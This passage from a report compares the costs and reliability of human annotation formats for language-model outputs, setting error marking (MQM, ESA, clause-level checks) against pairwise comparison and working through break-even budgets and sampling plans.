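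Marking both answers in a pair therefore took 12 minutes, and a comparison took one. The one-minute figure is too low for a pair judged on its own, because each answer the worker read counted towards three pairs. If reading takes up most of the time, judging a single pair would take about three minutes, and marking both answers would take four times as long. The rewriting is also useful when both answers share an error. Writing an answer to such a question from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

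Song and colleagues put the difference much lower for translation. They estimate that side-by-side ranking costs about a third less than MQM, so MQM would cost about 1.5 times as much as ranking. The figure comes from a footnote and is not a measured time.

*Error Span Annotation* gives measured times for MQM and a simpler scheme, ESA. In ESA, annotators mark each error as major or minor without choosing a category, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Pooling everyone's segments gives 29 and 38 seconds. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so by the first pair of figures an MQM segment cost nearly three times as much as an ESA one. The paper offers only a rough comparison with plain scoring, in which annotators mark no errors. It suggests that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much, but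 describes the difference in speed as anecdotal.

Raters can judge a longer text as a whole or in parts. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had freelancers check summaries of about 200 words against long source documents. Some rated each summary as a whole, while others judged whether the source supported each clause. In a test with planted errors, a clause took a median of 41 seconds, although the first five in a summary took 116 seconds each because the freelancers were still getting to know the document. At the median pace, a summary of that length, with around 20 clauses, would take about 14 minutes. The instructions for the whole-summary ratings allowed 35 minutes for three summaries of one document, or about 12 minutes each. Nobody timed those ratings, so the two methods may or may not take similar amounts of time.

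| Task | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair, as one of six (Wu and colleagues) | 1 minute | $0.28 |
| Mark and correct one answer (Wu and colleagues) | 6 minutes | $1.65 |
| Mark and score one segment with ESA | 34 seconds | Standard translator's wage |
| Mark one segment with MQM | 49 seconds | Twice that wage |
| Judge one clause of a summary (Krishna and colleagues) | 41 seconds | About $0.18 |

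### Training and agreement

ESA saves money partly because it doesn't need people trained in MQM's categories, which also makes it easier to use at scale. For example, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) draws on a translation contest in which professional translators used ESA on nearly 50,000 outputs.

ESA, the simpler scheme, may catch fewer errors, though. As an attention check, the ESA researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked 76% of these passages and ESA annotators only 56%. The damaged version scored below the original 86% of the time under ESA and 78% under MQM, so some ESA annotators evidently lowered the score without marking anything. For developers who want the marks themselves, these marking rates mean that ESA takes about 61 seconds of work per planted error marked and MQM about 64, so nearly all of ESA's advantage comes from its lower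 wage.

Who does the marking can matter more than the scheme, and even a yes-or-no question about one clause, though easy to explain, needs a careful reader. On the same translations, the MQM annotators in this study marked an average of 0.53 errors per segment, while those in an earlier MQM project had marked 3.37. Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap in their qualification task, which asked recruits to spot planted errors in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers with good records got 62% right, where guessing would get 50%, and freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%.

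Judging clauses made raters more consistent. On a 100-point scale, raters' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points when they rated it as a whole and 7.8 when the scores were built up from clauses. This is probably partly because a score based on the share of supported clauses doesn't depend on each rater's idea of what 70 out of 100 means. But all three raters also gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses from summaries of stories and 74% from summaries of medical papers, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

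The evidence on agreement is mixed for ESA. Two groups using ESA agreed better about segment scores than two groups using MQM (a rank correlation of 0.25 against 0.12), but the MQM groups had used different software. When the same people repeated their own work two months later, ESA had a lower rank correlation than MQM (0.15 against 0.21) but did better on a measure that takes the size of the differences into account (0.40 against 0.19).

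Agreement figures can't be compared directly across formats because they don't measure the same thing. Raters deciding which translation is better choose among three outcomes, while raters judging a clause choose between two. Agreement on the translations was low in all three of Song and colleagues' protocols. Annotators who mark passages freely decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends, so *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a separate statistic for these passages. High agreement also doesn't show that raters caught the errors, since two raters who both overlook the wrong year in a history of penicillin agree perfectly.

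### What comparisons are statistically good at

In principle a score carries more information than a comparison, but Shah and colleagues argue that comparisons can make up for this by being quicker and less noisy. In their spelling task, the median person took 144 seconds to compare the paragraphs and 525 seconds to count the mistakes in them.

They also worked out how well each method can recover the true values of $d$ items from $n$ judgments. If the noise in a single score has variance $\sigma_c^2$, the smallest average squared error that any calculation can guarantee is

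$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

The expression for comparisons is the same, except that it uses the variance of the noise in a comparison, multiplied by a factor known only to lie between two bounds. Extra judgments therefore improve both methods at the same rate, and the choice between them depends on the noise in each. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

The theorem's bounds are so far apart that almost any real task falls between them. Working through the 2014 version shows that comparisons are certain to do better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores, and certain to do worse only if it is more than about 70 times the noise in scores. The practical advice, to try both formats on a few items with known true values and measure the noise, is more useful than the theorem.

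Shah and colleagues then estimated the number of misspellings in each paragraph from five people's answers at a time. Comparisons recovered the order of the paragraphs better than counts did, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13, but were no better at recovering the numbers (a squared error of 0.358 against 0.350). Even that second result favored comparisons, because the researchers first rescaled both sets of estimates, and the true values, to run from −1 to 1, so ten extra misspellings in every paragraph would not have changed it. The theory also ignores errors common to every item, because it fixes the average true value at zero. The statistical case for comparisons therefore concerns how well they recover a ranking, and doesn't cover the number of errors that all the items share.

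Studies of taste also can't measure how well a format catches errors, because preferences have no correct answers. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked 600 crowd workers to judge ten paintings by giving one to five stars, by naming any positive number, and by choosing between pairs. The workers then saw the three resulting rankings, unlabeled, and picked the one that best fitted their preferences. They picked the ranking from pairs 243 times, the one from stars 107 times and the one from numbers 98 times.

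The pairs also took longer overall, since ten paintings make 45 pairs but need only ten star ratings. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that comparing every pair of $n$ items takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgments, though researchers can skip pairs with an obvious winner. The extra judgments matter when ranking a fixed set of models or pictures, but much less when training a reward model, where an answer usually appears in only one pair.

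Close contests are expensive too. Lee gives a rule of thumb for how many decisive votes it takes to have a 90% chance of detecting that one model is better:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.06 and the test needs about 731 votes to show which model people like more. If raters instead checked 731 answers to separate prompts and caught every error, developers could estimate an error rate near 30% to within about three percentage points.

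### A budget for 1,000 pairs

Suppose developers have 1,000 pairs of answers, 30% of the answers contain an error, and raters notice every error. Marking all 2,000 answers individually records 600 faulty ones. Comparisons can reflect an error only when one answer in a pair is faulty and the other isn't. That happens in 84 pairs if the correlation between the answers' errors is 0.8, and in 420 if it is 0.

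Marking a pair is therefore the cheaper way to record an error as long as it costs less than 600/84, or about 7.1 times, the price of a comparison in the first case, and 600/420, or about 1.4 times, in the second. For any error rate $p$ and correlation $\rho$, the break-even price ratio is

$$\frac{2p}{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)} = \frac{1}{(1-p)(1-\rho)}$$

When errors are rare, this depends almost entirely on the correlation. For each price ratio from the start of the section, the next table gives the correlation above which marking is the better choice, with the error rate kept at 30%.

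| Price of marking a pair, relative to comparing it | Where the ratio comes from | Marking is cheaper per error if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Song and colleagues' estimate | 0.05 |
| 4 | Wu and colleagues' times, if a single pair takes three minutes | 0.64 |
| 12 | Wu and colleagues' times, with six pairs judged together | 0.88 |

The typical correlation in the programming tests described earlier was 0.74, and correlations for models using web search and other tools ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Marking is better for all of these models at Song and colleagues' ratio, but worse for most of them at a ratio of 12. At a ratio of 4, either format could be better.

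At Wu and colleagues' rates, marking everything costs $3,300, or $5.50 per faulty answer. If a comparison takes three minutes and costs about $0.83, the 1,000 comparisons cost $825, or $9.82 per error at a correlation of 0.8 and $1.96 per error at a correlation of 0.

At a correlation of 0.8, 516 of the 600 records come from pairs in which both answers are wrong. These records help with filtering and with finding prompts that need a corrected answer, but developers who only want a preference would be collecting records they won't use.

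Real raters also miss errors. If they miss half in both formats, each recorded error costs twice as much, but the break-even ratios stay the same. The ratios change if raters notice more errors in one format than in the other. If they notice 60% of errors when marking and 40% when comparing, the ratios rise by half, to 10.7 and 2.1. If those rates are reversed, the ratios fall to 4.8 and 0.95. At 0.95, marking wouldn't be worth even the price of a comparison. It is still unknown which format helps raters notice more errors in chatbot answers.

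False marks add to the cost. Suppose raters notice half the errors and also wrongly mark 5% of the 1,400 error-free answers. They produce 300 correct marks and 70 false ones. If a second person reviews each marked answer for another $1.65, the cost of finding each real error rises from $11 to about $13, assuming the reviewers are always right. With a much better model, whose answers contain an error only 3% of the time, the same raters would produce 30 correct marks and 97 false ones, so review would be essential. A rater who wrongly suspects an error can also get a pairwise comparison wrong, but leaves no mark for a reviewer to check.

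### Marking only a sample

Developers could compare all 1,000 pairs for $825 and mark the answers in a random 100 of them for another $330. If raters notice every error and the correlation is 0.8, the sample would show the error rate to within about nine points. It would also give a rough estimate of the correlation, the other number the break-even formula needs. But it would record only about 60 of the 600 faulty answers, so it would do little to remove them.

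Choosing the sample more carefully might do better. Lee analyzes a two-stage plan for comparisons, in which developers divide a small first batch evenly among types of prompt, then use the rest on the types where people's preferences are clearest. This helps only when a few types carry most of the signal. When the signal is spread evenly, as it mostly was in the Arena votes he examined, no plan does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion. His result concerns which of two models people prefer, but the same logic plausibly applies to errors. Focusing on history answers makes sense if most of the wrong dates are there, but targeting one type of answer wouldn't help if errors turn up everywhere.

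Adding detail in stages also reduces cost. ESA leaves out error categories, and its designers note that someone can classify the marked errors later. An expert would then look only at passages that a cheaper annotator had already marked, so this doesn't help catch errors that annotator missed.

The most direct evidence for partial marking comes from Krishna and colleagues, who reused their clause judgments to simulate each rater checking only some of the clauses. With a random half, the summaries' scores kept much the same order as with a full check (rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. Giving each rater a different half worked better than giving them all the same one. On the medical summaries, checking 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than rating each summary as a whole.

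They add that the method may fail on texts with very few errors, and that the summaries they tested had many. If the wrong year is an answer's only mistake, a rater who checks a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of never looking at it.
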